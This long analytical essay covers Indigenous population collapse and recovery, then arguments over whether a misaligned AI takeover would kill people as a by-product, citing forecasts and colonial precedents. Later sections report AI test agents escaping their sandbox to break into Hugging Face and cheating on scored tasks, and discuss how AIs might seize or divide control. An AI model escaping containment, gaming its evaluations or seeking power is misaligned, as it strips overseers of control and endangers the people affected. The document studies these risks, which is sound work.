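Births and deaths account for 54 per cent of the growth. Immigration can't explain much of the rest, because only 2.4 per cent of American Indians in 1990 had been born abroad. Passel concludes that people who had previously given another race now called themselves American Indian. His clearest evidence is the count of American Indians born in the 1940s, which rose from about 96,000 when they were under ten to 223,000 in 1990, when they were in their forties. Censuses often miss young children, but not enough of them to explain that increase.

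Births and deaths alone would still have more than doubled the population in thirty years, at about 2.9 per cent a year. That rate may be somewhat too high, because death records often give Native people the wrong race (Haozous, Strickland and colleagues, 2014, *Blood Politics, Ethnic Identity, and Racial Misclassification*). The births also include children of people who had only recently begun to identify as American Indian.

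People leave the American Indian category as well as join it. Liebler, Bhaskar and Rastogi (2014), in *Dynamics of Race*, linked the 2000 and 2010 census answers of 3.1 million people who had reported being American Indian at least once. Fewer than a third gave the same race and Hispanic origin both times. About 158,000 people moved from non-Hispanic American Indian alone to non-Hispanic white alone, and 173,000 moved the other way, so more than 330,000 people changed their answers for a net change of 15,000. The linked records are not a representative sample, but they show that the people counted as American Indian can be a rather different group from one census to the next.

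The 2020 figures need even more care. Between 2010 and 2020, the number of people reporting American Indian or Alaska Native alone rose by 27 per cent, and the number reporting it with another race rose by 160 per cent (Census Bureau, *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country*, 2021). Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, attribute much of the growth in multiracial totals to new coding rules. If someone ticked only "white" but listed Cherokee among several family origins, the bureau's software reclassified that person as both white and American Indian. The bureau calls its changes an improvement and has not published totals under the old rules.

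The "alone" group grew largely because the 2020 form gave Aztec and Maya as examples of American Indian answers for the first time. The Census Bureau's *A Look at the Largest American Indian and Alaska Native Tribes* (2023) puts the number of people reporting only a Latin American Indian identity at 766,112, up 345 per cent since 2010. This increase of about 590,000 accounts for roughly three-quarters of the group's growth. Many of these people or their parents came from Mexico or Central America, so they are not descendants of the people counted in 1890. The number reporting only an American Indian identity from within the United States grew by 11.6 per cent, to about 2.16 million. This is probably the best figure to compare with the nadir, and it is about nine times as large.

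### Crash and rebound in Amazonia

Most of the peoples in the table reached their lowest populations before anyone could track a recovery year by year, but in Brazil censuses have tracked some recoveries almost from the beginning. In *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014) assembled the records of 238 surviving Indigenous societies in Brazil.

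For 22 of these societies, there are population estimates from before sustained peaceful contact, on average 45 years earlier. These earlier populations were on average 5.5 times as large as those at contact. Much of the loss therefore came before outsiders had settled relations with these peoples, presumably through violence and infections passed on by neighbours. In 24 societies with good records for the twenty years after contact, the population fell by another 43 per cent on average, reaching its lowest point about nine years after contact.

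About 85 per cent of the surviving societies then grew, most of them by 3 to 4 per cent a year, among the fastest growth rates ever recorded in human populations. A society would need about 44 years to make up a 5.5-fold loss at 4 per cent a year, or about 62 years at 2.8 per cent, the long-run rate in the researchers' statistical model. Epidemics tend to kill infants and old people, leaving a population largely of adults who can have children. Some of the growth also came from groups merging or taking in newcomers.

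These rates describe only the societies that survived. Hamilton and his colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of Brazil's Indigenous societies have died out since the sixteenth century. Half the surviving societies with suitable records fell to 108 people or fewer. The researchers conclude that a viable population needs about 100 people, but that figure is simply the survivors' median low point, and many recovered from fewer. In their computer simulation, which is more useful on this question, a group of two people had a 98 per cent chance of dying out within a century, and a group of more than 500 had almost none. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* suggests that a group's prospects are reasonable above 30 to 50 people.

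*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, by Robert Walker, Lisa Sattenspiel and Kim Hill (2015), compiles accounts of 117 outbreaks in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The outbreaks killed more than 11,000 people. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three-quarters of the outbreaks with a named disease. The average death rate was 25 per cent of the population a year, but it ranged from under 1 to 97 per cent.

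Death rates fell over the decades, and also the longer a society had been in contact. The researchers' model predicts that an epidemic in a society first contacted in 1963 would have killed about 24 per cent of its people that year, while one twenty years later would have killed only about 9 per cent. For a society first contacted in 2015, the model predicts 10 per cent. These are averages from widely scattered data, and the sample has only four epidemics after 2000, two of them hepatitis, which rarely kills. Such rapid improvement is hard to explain by inherited resistance. It fits better with childhood exposure, vaccination and medical care, whose effects the study cannot separate.

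Hamilton and his colleagues found no sign that populations recovered faster when contact came later or when they lived closer to roads and towns. Both findings could be true, because medicine might reduce deaths in an epidemic without changing how quickly the survivors have children, and distance to a town is a poor measure of whether people received medical care.

### What helped peoples survive

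For some peoples, recovery depended most on land. In 1864 the US Army marched thousands of Navajo to Bosque Redondo, a camp in eastern New Mexico, where at least 2,000 died. In 1868 General Sherman proposed moving the survivors to what is now Oklahoma. Their leader Barboncito refused, and the treaty they signed that year allowed them to return to part of their own country. They rebuilt their herds, and the government later enlarged the reservation several times. The 2020 census counted about 315,000 Navajo, 14.6 per cent of its American Indian "alone" total.

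Keeping their land did not always protect colonized peoples from population decline, as Fiji shows. After the measles epidemic of 1875, the first British governor, Arthur Gordon, banned the sale of Fijian land, and more than four-fifths of the islands stayed in Fijian hands. He also brought in labourers from India so that planters would not take workers from Fijian villages. The number of Fijians still fell from about 115,000 in 1881 to 84,000 in 1921 because of infant deaths, whooping cough, dysentery and finally influenza. It then recovered, reaching about 475,000 in 2007. Secure land probably did more to help this recovery than to slow the earlier decline.

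Where colonists took the good land, people could take refuge in remote or difficult country. A few hundred Seminole stayed in the Florida Everglades after three wars with the United States, and the present Seminole Tribe of Florida descends largely from them. In the eighteenth century the Portuguese forced Indigenous people into settlements on the Rio Branco, in northern Brazil, where epidemics spread. Uprisings and mass escapes followed, according to research by the anthropologist Nádia Farage cited in *Afro-Indigenous Cosmographies of Mobility*. The colonists eventually sent captives to other parts of the Amazon, from which they could not get home. Escape must have saved some people from crowding and overwork, though those who fled could also carry infections to new places.

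The colonizers' need for workers protected people only when replacements were scarce. Mine owners on Hispaniola, who could import captives from other islands, had little reason to spare the Taíno. In Mexico, the Crown collected tribute from villagers every year, so it had a lasting reason to preserve their villages. It recognized Indigenous town councils and communal land, and from the 1590s a special court in Mexico City heard Indigenous complaints. Villagers used the court constantly, against landowners, priests and one another. The protection was often weak, but few colonized peoples elsewhere had anything comparable.

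In 1837, as the smallpox epidemic that killed most of the Mandan was moving north, William Todd, a Hudson's Bay Company trader with medical training, began vaccinating Cree at Fort Pelly, in present-day Saskatchewan. He taught some of them to vaccinate others. The company depended on Indigenous hunters, so it had a commercial reason to help, but the vaccine spread because the Cree accepted it and continued the vaccinations themselves. Many of their unvaccinated Assiniboine neighbours died.

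In *Cherokee Medicine, Colonial Germs* (2015), the historian Paul Kelton describes eighteenth-century Cherokee towns that isolated the sick and restricted travel during smallpox outbreaks. He argues that war made those epidemics deadly more than ignorance of disease did. Other Indigenous peoples made up their losses by taking in outsiders. In the seventeenth century, the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, adopted many war captives, which kept their villages populated but depleted those of their neighbours.

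Political organization mattered most once the worst epidemics were over. Māori had signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain in 1840, and although the colonial government broke many of its terms, it remained a basis for claims. From 1900 Māui Pōmare and Peter Buck (Te Rangi Hīroa), both Māori doctors, led a campaign for clean water, better housing and vaccination, working through elected Māori councils. The Māori population had already stopped falling, but the campaign probably sped up its recovery.

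Acquired immunity eventually helped almost everywhere, once smallpox had returned often enough that most adults had survived it. This immunity did not protect against tuberculosis or dysentery, and it came too late for the smallest groups.

### Disputed extinctions

Some peoples never recovered. The Beothuk of Newfoundland moved inland to avoid European fishermen and lost access to the salmon and seals they lived on. Hunger, tuberculosis and violence reduced their numbers, and Shanawdithit, usually described as the last of them, died in 1829. According to Mi'kmaq oral tradition, some Beothuk joined their neighbours. If so, some Beothuk families survived after their community ended.

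A people can come very close to dying out and still survive. Hamilton and his colleagues counted four surviving Juma in Brazil. The last older man among them, Aruká, died of Covid-19 in 2021, but his daughters had married men of another people, and the family has chosen to raise the children as Juma. Hamilton and his colleagues also recorded a man known only as Tanaru, who had lived alone for decades after the rest of his group died. He was found dead in 2022, and nobody has claimed descent from his people.

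The obstacles to recovery were often as much social as medical. Too few births slowed recovery among the Taíno and the Aboriginal peoples of Victoria. Governments in Australia and North America later took many children from their families and discouraged them from speaking their languages, which could end a community even though its members survived.

Many Puerto Ricans have Indigenous ancestry, although Spanish writers described the Taíno as almost gone by the 1540s and many histories call them extinct. In the early 2000s Juan Carlos Martínez-Cruzado and his colleagues reported that 61 per cent of the Puerto Ricans they sampled carried Indigenous mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers. Indigenous ancestors contributed much less to the rest of their DNA, perhaps 10 to 15 per cent, which would be expected if most of those ancestors were women who had children with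 men from elsewhere. In 2018 Hannes Schroeder and his colleagues sequenced a genome about a thousand years old from the Bahamas and found that it closely resembled the Indigenous part of present-day Puerto Rican ancestry.

The Taíno have living descendants, but DNA can't establish whether they survived as a people. Members of Taíno organizations in Puerto Rico, the Dominican Republic and the United States point to words, crops, healing practices and family traditions passed down by rural people as evidence that they did. Critics such as the historian Gabriel Haslip-Viera regard the Taíno movement as a modern revival that plays down African ancestry. The evidence for biological descent is much stronger than the evidence for a continuous community, but officials stopped recording people as "Indian", which removed much of the evidence such a community would have left.

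The claim that Aboriginal Tasmanians had become extinct was wrong. Several thousand lived in Tasmania when the British arrived in 1803. War and disease killed most of them within thirty years, and George Augustus Robinson persuaded or forced about 200 survivors to move to Flinders Island, where most soon died. When Truganini died in 1876, the colony declared her the last Tasmanian. But Aboriginal women, some of them abducted, had been living with sealers on the Bass Strait islands since the early 1800s, and their descendants still formed a community there. Fanny Cochrane Smith, born on Flinders Island, also outlived Truganini by almost thirty years and had eleven children.

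The dispute in Tasmania is now over who counts as Aboriginal. In the 2021 census about 30,000 people there identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre, which represents many of the island families, considers the figure greatly inflated and objected when the state stopped requiring documentary proof of ancestry in 2016. Others reply that families who hid their descent for generations can't be expected to have papers. Some of the 30,000 come from mainland peoples. Census answers in Australia also change over time. *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011* cites a finding that about 10 per cent of people recorded as Indigenous in Australia in 2006 were not recorded as such in 2011.

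### What a larger population leaves out

A colonized people's population can recover while they continue to lose land. Between 1887 and 1934, a US policy of dividing reservations into private plots reduced Native landholding from about 138 million acres to 48 million. The counted Native population grew by about a third over roughly the same period.

A population could recover while its language declined. Hawaii made English the language of its schools in 1896, and by the early 1980s only a few dozen children spoke Hawaiian, although the number of Hawaiians had been rising for seventy years. Parents and teachers opened the first Hawaiian-language preschools in 1984, and there are now thousands of younger speakers. In New Zealand only about a fifth of Māori can hold a conversation in the Māori language.

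Identifying as Indigenous on a census also gives a person no right to self-government. Each American tribe sets its own rules for citizenship, as *Misracialization of Indigenous people in population health and mortality studies* explains, and many people who identify as Native American on the census would not qualify. The Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides care mainly to tribal citizens and their descendants, served about 2.5 million people when the 2010 census counted 5.2 million American Indians and Alaska Natives. The United States recognizes no Native Hawaiian government, although Native Hawaiians had an internationally recognized kingdom until American and European residents overthrew it in 1893.

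Health has improved more slowly than population size. The Māori population grew more than tenfold in the century after its lowest point. *Indigenous well-being in four countries* reports that Māori life expectancy rose from 69.4 years in 1996 to 71.1 in 2001, when the figure for New Zealand as a whole was above 75.

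## The argument that an indifferent AI would kill people as a by-product

Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers and users did not want. Some think a misaligned system with enough power would kill most or all people without wishing to harm them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, are the most pessimistic. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that everyone will die if any group uses methods like today's to build an AI far more capable than people, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), Soares is slightly more cautious and calls this "the most likely outcome".

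### The argument step by step

1. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain effective control and humans cannot regain it.
2. Very different goals give these systems the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring energy, materials and computing power. Researchers call this claim instrumental convergence.
3. The systems therefore expand industry as far and as fast as they can.
4. Growth on that scale makes the Earth uninhabitable, for example by overheating it or by taking the land and sunlight that people need to grow food.
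5. Keeping people alive would slow the growth or use up resources, even if only slightly.
6. The systems give human survival no weight, and nobody else gives them a reason to protect it.

If all six claims are true, people die although no AI aimed at their deaths.

The economist Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, illustrates instrumental convergence with an AI whose job is to clean a factory. The AI is more likely to succeed if it can gather supplies, and much the same is true of almost any other job.

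In a 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares defended the rest of the argument. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that an AI need neither love nor hate people, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things also contain energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. This seems a weak motive by itself, because the energy can be gained only once. His stronger example is that an AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would leave the Earth to freeze, even if it had no use for anything on the planet.

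Soares adds that an AI would have reason to get rid of people because they might build a rival AI. In that case, the AI would be killing people to protect itself, not as a by-product of pursuing another goal.

He limits the post to an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Whether a real system would be indifferent is a separate question. He thinks making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it share human goals in general.

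### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, replied in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought a takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, not 99 per cent, and that Soares had skipped the most important question. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources, in which case even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough for it to spare them.

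A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and a billionth is about $100,000. People spend far more than that on things most of them care little about. Christiano's examples include protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

For an AI, the main drawback of sparing people is delay, because it would have to build more slowly or carefully to keep the Earth habitable. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. How much an AI would lose from a month's delay depends heavily on its situation, as some invented figures show.

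| Situation | Cost of waiting a month | Same share of a $100 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|
| One AI in control, which values each of the next ten billion years equally | 1 part in 120 billion | about $800 |
| One AI in control, which values each year 10 per cent less than the year before | 0.9 per cent | about $900 billion |
| Two rival AIs, each doubling its industry every month, which end up dividing all resources in proportion to their size | a third of what it would have had | about $33 trillion |

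An AI with slight concern for people would spare them in the first situation and probably not in the others. Christiano therefore thought that conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' delay would barely matter to AI systems as a whole, but it could make one of them lose a war. Weaker systems might also kill people to win control, and some might have goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He thought each of these was a more likely cause of death than complete indifference. Some of the deaths would still be by-products, since two AI systems racing each other could ruin the climate without either of them wanting to.

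Soares replied that he did not expect long fights over resources, because a single AI would probably gain a decisive lead quickly. Another commenter found that unlikely. But several AI systems might be no safer than one, since they could agree to divide the world among themselves and exclude people from the agreement.

Soares also conceded that an AI might well care a little about "something kinda like humans". He thought it could satisfy that concern by making altered copies of people, and he would count that as killing the originals. The two men therefore disagree partly about what counts as survival. Neither has direct evidence of what a superhuman system would prefer. This lack of evidence counts against confidence that it would spare people, and also against Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that it would not.

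### Forecasts of how many people would die

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to quantify the argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, on average about half of all living people will die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

Greenblatt agrees that fully indifferent AIs would kill everyone, probably through industrial expansion. But he thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might have acquired some concern for people during training, or they might expect a reward for sparing them, for example from aliens they meet later who value the survival of other species. He sees a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be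 impatient, competing with one another or too disorganized to act on it. Together, these estimates give a 68 per cent chance that a slight motive exists and saves people. Allowing for AIs that care a good deal more, or that do not want to expand quickly, raises the chance of avoiding mass death from industrial expansion to about 75 per cent.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
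| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts (if industry has not caused extinction) | about 25% of people on average | 5% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or drastically alter them | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

In this forecast, industrial expansion kills about 30 per cent of people on average, which is three-fifths of the expected deaths. By-products are therefore the largest cause of death, followed fairly closely by deliberate killing. These shares depend partly on which deaths are counted first. A takeover would presumably come before most of the industrial growth, so anyone who died in it would not be counted among those killed later by industrial effects such as boiling oceans.

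Greenblatt also sets a low bar for survival. An AI with very little concern for people might destroy the natural world and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He thinks the software option could take as little as a trillionth of the AI's resources, but he counts it as death unless the person would accept it on reflection.

The forecast depends heavily on the guess about the AIs' motives. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AIs would care even slightly at 10 to 15 per cent. If 12 per cent replaces the forecast's 85, the chance of people being saved by slight concern drops from 68 per cent to about 10. Greenblatt seems to have changed his mind too. In the earlier discussion under Soares's post, a commenter whom others call Ryan first gave a 50 per cent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover, and later lowered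 it to about 20. Greenblatt does not think such differences should affect what people do about the risk, since a takeover would be terrible either way.

In 2026 another writer on AI, Levin, responded to Greenblatt with a more divided forecast. He gives a 63 per cent chance that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) kills less than 1 per cent of humanity, a 29 per cent chance that humans go extinct or only a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions, and an 8 per cent chance of anything in between. These figures include futures in which AI does not take over. If it does, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

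Levin doubts that billions of people would die passively while the oceans heated up. He expects them to fight, which would either stop the AI early or provoke it into exterminating them. Armies, hospitals and power grids hold deaths down while they work, but deaths can rise suddenly once they fail. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, he says, about half kill everyone on board and few kill an intermediate share. He also thinks a misaligned AI might behave irrationally, in which case calculating what it would lose by killing people offers little reassurance.

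The comparison with aircraft is weak. Passengers share one cabin and one impact, but people live all over the planet, and disasters on that scale, including the colonial epidemics, have hit some places far harder than others. His point about resistance is better. If he is right, many deaths that might have been by-products would instead be deliberate, because people would resist an AI that was destroying what they lived on.

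Forecasts in the news usually combine the chance of a takeover with the chance of dying in one, so readers can't compare them directly with Greenblatt's. The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Greenblatt's 25 per cent would give a total of 10 per cent if a takeover were 40 per cent likely. Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026) reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

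### Extinction without a takeover or a plan

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort possible cases of "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, by who, if anyone, intended to kill. That could be a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. In the remaining case, unintentional omnicide, people accept deadly side effects as an unavoidable part of industrial progress. This route to mass death does not begin with AI systems seizing power.

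In one scenario, companies hand their correspondence to AI systems, and humanoid robots become common. People befriend the robots, and some countries grant them legal rights, including the right to hold office. From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do almost all paid work. They also become the main buyers of goods, so most of the economy no longer depends on human customers. Landowners then earn more from solar panels and other equipment for machines than from crops. Food becomes scarce, and in some regions factories release pollution that poisons people but doesn't harm machines. People protest, but they have lost their economic and political power. Within a few years of the end of farming, most of those still alive die of starvation or other effects of the machine economy.

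In Amartya Sen's terms, these people starve because they have lost their entitlement to food. Starvation causes most of the deaths, but some are intended, since machines kill violent protesters "as pests".

Critch and Tsimerman give no probability for this story, and many things would have to go wrong in turn. For example, governments would have to let robots own property and vote, and then fail to protect farmland as food ran out. But the story does expose a gap in the argument that sparing people would take few resources. Even if the total were tiny, a landowner who kept growing food would lose money to neighbours who switched to solar panels. Many owners could care about human survival and still not preserve enough farmland unless they had some way to act together.

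### Would trade be worth more than seizure?

Thompson objects that even an AI with no concern for people might do better by leaving them alive and productive. His example is an AI that needs zinc owned by humans. If a government can punish theft, and punishing it costs less than tolerating it, the AI will buy the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move their production to a rival that takes less, so the first AI has a reason to limit what it takes.

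An AI with no rivals could still prefer to tax people every year rather than take everything they have, because people who lose everything produce little afterwards. Suppose that robbing them yields *S* tonnes of zinc this year and *s* tonnes in each later year, while a tax yields *T* tonnes a year. Let *δ* be the value the AI places on next year's zinc as a fraction of this year's. Thompson shows that the AI will choose the tax if *δ*(*S* − *s*) is at least *S* − *T*. If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 30, then *δ* must be at least 70/90, or about 0.78. An AI with no natural lifespan might well value future zinc that highly.

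Even an AI with no long-term interest in people might pay for goods in advance, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has produced yet, and people could refuse to produce more than they need for themselves. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is short-sighted and people can neither punish it nor leave.

Soares answers that a strong enough AI could replace its trading partners, and that it would take people apart once it could turn their matter into something more useful. He points out that the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and that many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them.

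Replacing people with robots changes the result of Thompson's calculation. Suppose the AI takes everything and then puts robots on the same land, where they produce 60 tonnes a year. Every year, including the first, it gets more than the tax would bring, so it will take everything however patient it is, even though patience protected people in the original example.

Thompson replies in part that people would keep a comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might gain by spending its time on harder problems and leaving the zinc to them. But this does not guarantee that people could earn enough to eat, or that the land that feeds them would not be worth more for something else. Thompson also assumes that people whom the AI ignores can go on supporting themselves, whereas Soares argues that being ignored would kill them. Trade would therefore protect people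 most from early systems that still depend on human workers, and least from one that can build its own workforce.

Thompson and Greenblatt also disagree about AIs with only short-term goals, which some researchers hope would be safer. Thompson warns that such an AI would have more reason to seize everything at once. Greenblatt notes that it would also have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal. Both could be right, in which case short-term goals would make takeovers less likely but more deadly.

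### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

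The agents broke in deliberately, but METR's finding gives no sign that they were hostile towards Hugging Face. They harmed it because its systems were useful for another aim. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a follow-up to the book, describes OpenAI's agents that summer as working together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This is roughly the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, though people could still stop these agents.

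Christiano called the damage from this attack and similar events "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026). According to the summary that accompanies his lectures, the attack followed much the same course as an attempted takeover would, but the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to gain complete control. The attack therefore supports the claim that an AI can do harm without ill will, but it provides little evidence about whether a much more powerful system would let people die.

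### Christiano's view in November 2026

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI, in Toronto that November. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if humanity could not keep its environment habitable.

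If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about even. He hopes the risk is much lower because he does not expect them to go that fast. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. He stressed in the lecture that any such number is a subjective opinion, since there are no comparable past events from which to calculate it.

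Christiano also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This could be true at a probability below 50 per cent, as long as it was higher than the probability of dying from heart disease, cancer or any other single cause. He said a takeover would end human self-determination even if everyone survived.

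## How far the colonial cases support the argument about AI

Writers on AI use colonial history to argue that a small but more capable group can take control of a much larger society, and that such a group may then kill people without meaning to. Many of these writers cite the conquest of the Americas without making clear which of the two claims it is meant to support.

According to The New York Sun, Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, thinks the arrival of misaligned superintelligence should be compared to Europeans colonizing the Americas. An online catalogue of precedents for AI catastrophe lists the conquistadors, the European division of Africa, and the British settlement of Australia, where settlers gave Aboriginal values and institutions almost no weight. It suggests that an AI might treat human institutions the same way. But a list of disasters can't show how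 often powerful groups cause them. In American Samoa in 1918 and Bihar in 1874, foreign rulers had similar power over the people they governed and used it to keep them alive.

### Did disease conquer Mexico and Peru?

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the most detailed version of the takeover argument. It describes three small expeditions. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. The Europeans had better weapons than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better, and they fought among themselves. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

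Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to somewhat better technology and experience in strategy and diplomacy, and thinks a similar advantage might be enough for an AI to take over. He was answering people who thought it would need more power than the rest of the world combined. An AI could advise one human faction, help it win and end up ruling it. He also expects AIs to be able to conquer the world while competing fiercely with one another, as the conquistadors did.

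Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. By his account, smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. He also pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Incas. Africans already had some immunity to Old World diseases, and malaria killed Europeans who went to Africa.

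Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Albuquerque, and that even if an epidemic had cut the Aztecs' or Incas' strength by 90 per cent, the Spaniards would still have beaten a power 1,000 times their size, rather than 10,000. Barnett thought this badly understated the damage, because a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people may no longer have a working chain of command. Kokotajlo accepted part of the criticism and added to his essay the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories.

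The order of events in Mexico supports Kokotajlo's view. Cortés had allied with the Aztecs' enemies, the Tlaxcalans, and taken the emperor hostage before smallpox reached the capital in 1520. The population took decades to fall by anything like 90 per cent. Peru fits Barnett's view better, although historians are not certain that smallpox killed Huayna Capac. Calling the conquerors of either empire a "small force" is misleading. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous allies, so Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of his army. An AI that took over in this way would need a great many people on its side, at least until it had won.

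Both men were trying to explain conquest rather than count the people who died as a by-product. If Barnett is right, though, a side effect of contact also destroyed people's ability to resist. Rinderpest had a similar effect on the Maasai. By contrast, Albuquerque's soldiers massacred people at Goa, but his conquests caused no population collapse, because the Portuguese wanted ports and brought no diseases that were new to the region. A takeover can therefore happen without mass death, so the argument that a takeover would lead to mass death needs separate evidence.

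### Deaths without a plan to kill

The rinderpest panzootic and the Indian famine of 1876–78 show that people can cause mass death while pursuing other goals. The Italian officers who landed infected cattle at Massawa wanted to feed their troops. Lord Lytton and Richard Temple wanted to limit spending and leave the grain trade alone, and at least five million people died. These cases strengthen the argument about AI because they counter the objection that a system with no reason to hate people would have no reason to kill them.

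The colonial cases support the argument about AI less than their death tolls suggest. The officials in India did not cause the drought, and the Italians did not know they were importing a plague. In the usual AI argument, by contrast, the system's own industry makes the Earth uninhabitable. Southeastern Australia is a closer match because the squatters' own sheep ruined the food and water that Aboriginal people lived on. However, nobody can say how many of the deaths there this caused.

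The colonial cases are also better evidence for mass death than for extinction. Epidemics slowed when most survivors were immune, and famines eased when the rains returned, but industrial expansion by AI would not necessarily stop when people began to die. Some small peoples did disappear as communities, including the Beothuk, whom Europeans had cut off from the coast. Larger peoples usually had some land left or somewhere to retreat to, which humanity would not have if the whole planet became uninhabitable.

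### Precautions that officials did not take

Paul Christiano hopes that an AI with even a slight preference for keeping people alive would do so, because he guesses it would take only a billionth to a trillionth of the AI's resources. Colonial officials often had at least a slight preference of this kind, so their record is a partial test of his hope. The table compares his guess with the cost of some precautions.

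| Precaution | Approximate cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the Talune's passengers at Apia, 1918 | One hour | Nobody did it |
| An extra half-pound of rice a day for a million people on relief works, Madras, 1877 | 1 per cent of the Indian government's revenue, if continued for a year | Temple cut the ration, and Madras later raised it |
| Relief at the Bihar standard across the famine area, 1876–78 | 30 per cent of annual revenue | The government did not attempt it |
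| Sparing humanity after an AI takeover | A billionth to a trillionth of the AI's resources (Christiano's guess) | Unknown |

The estimate for the Madras ration uses the price of the Burmese rice that the government bought for Bihar, about 4 rupees per 100 pounds. At that price, an extra half-pound a day for a million people would have cost about 7 million rupees a year. Grain was probably more expensive in 1877, so the true cost would have been higher.

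As a share of available resources, the check at Apia was about as small as Christiano's higher figure. If half a million New Zealanders each worked 2,000 hours a year, one hour was a billionth of the country's annual labour. Captain Atkinson had no instructions and misunderstood what the steward told him, so he never realized that he faced a choice between an hour of his time and Samoan lives. A very capable AI would be less likely to make that mistake, so Apia is weak evidence against Christiano.

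Madras is better evidence, because W. R. Cornish had told the government that the ration was too small. The officials who set it were not all heartless. Temple, for example, had saved people in Bihar and been attacked for the expense, but by 1877 he also had a government to please and an economic theory to follow. The argument about AI is somewhat stronger for this, since an AI's other aims could likewise outweigh a slight concern for people, even where acting on that concern would take few resources. But 1 per cent is ten million times as much as a billionth, and someone who would not give up 1 per cent of their resources might still give up a billionth.

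### War and competition

War increased the sacrifices that precautions required and made governments less willing to make them. In Bengal, British commanders removed the boats in 1942 because they feared a Japanese landing, and in 1943 ministers in London refused to provide ships for grain because they wanted them for the war. In peacetime, merchants could have brought in rice without anyone giving up a military campaign. At Massawa, Italy was trying to expand into territory that Ethiopia claimed, and needed meat for its troops quickly.

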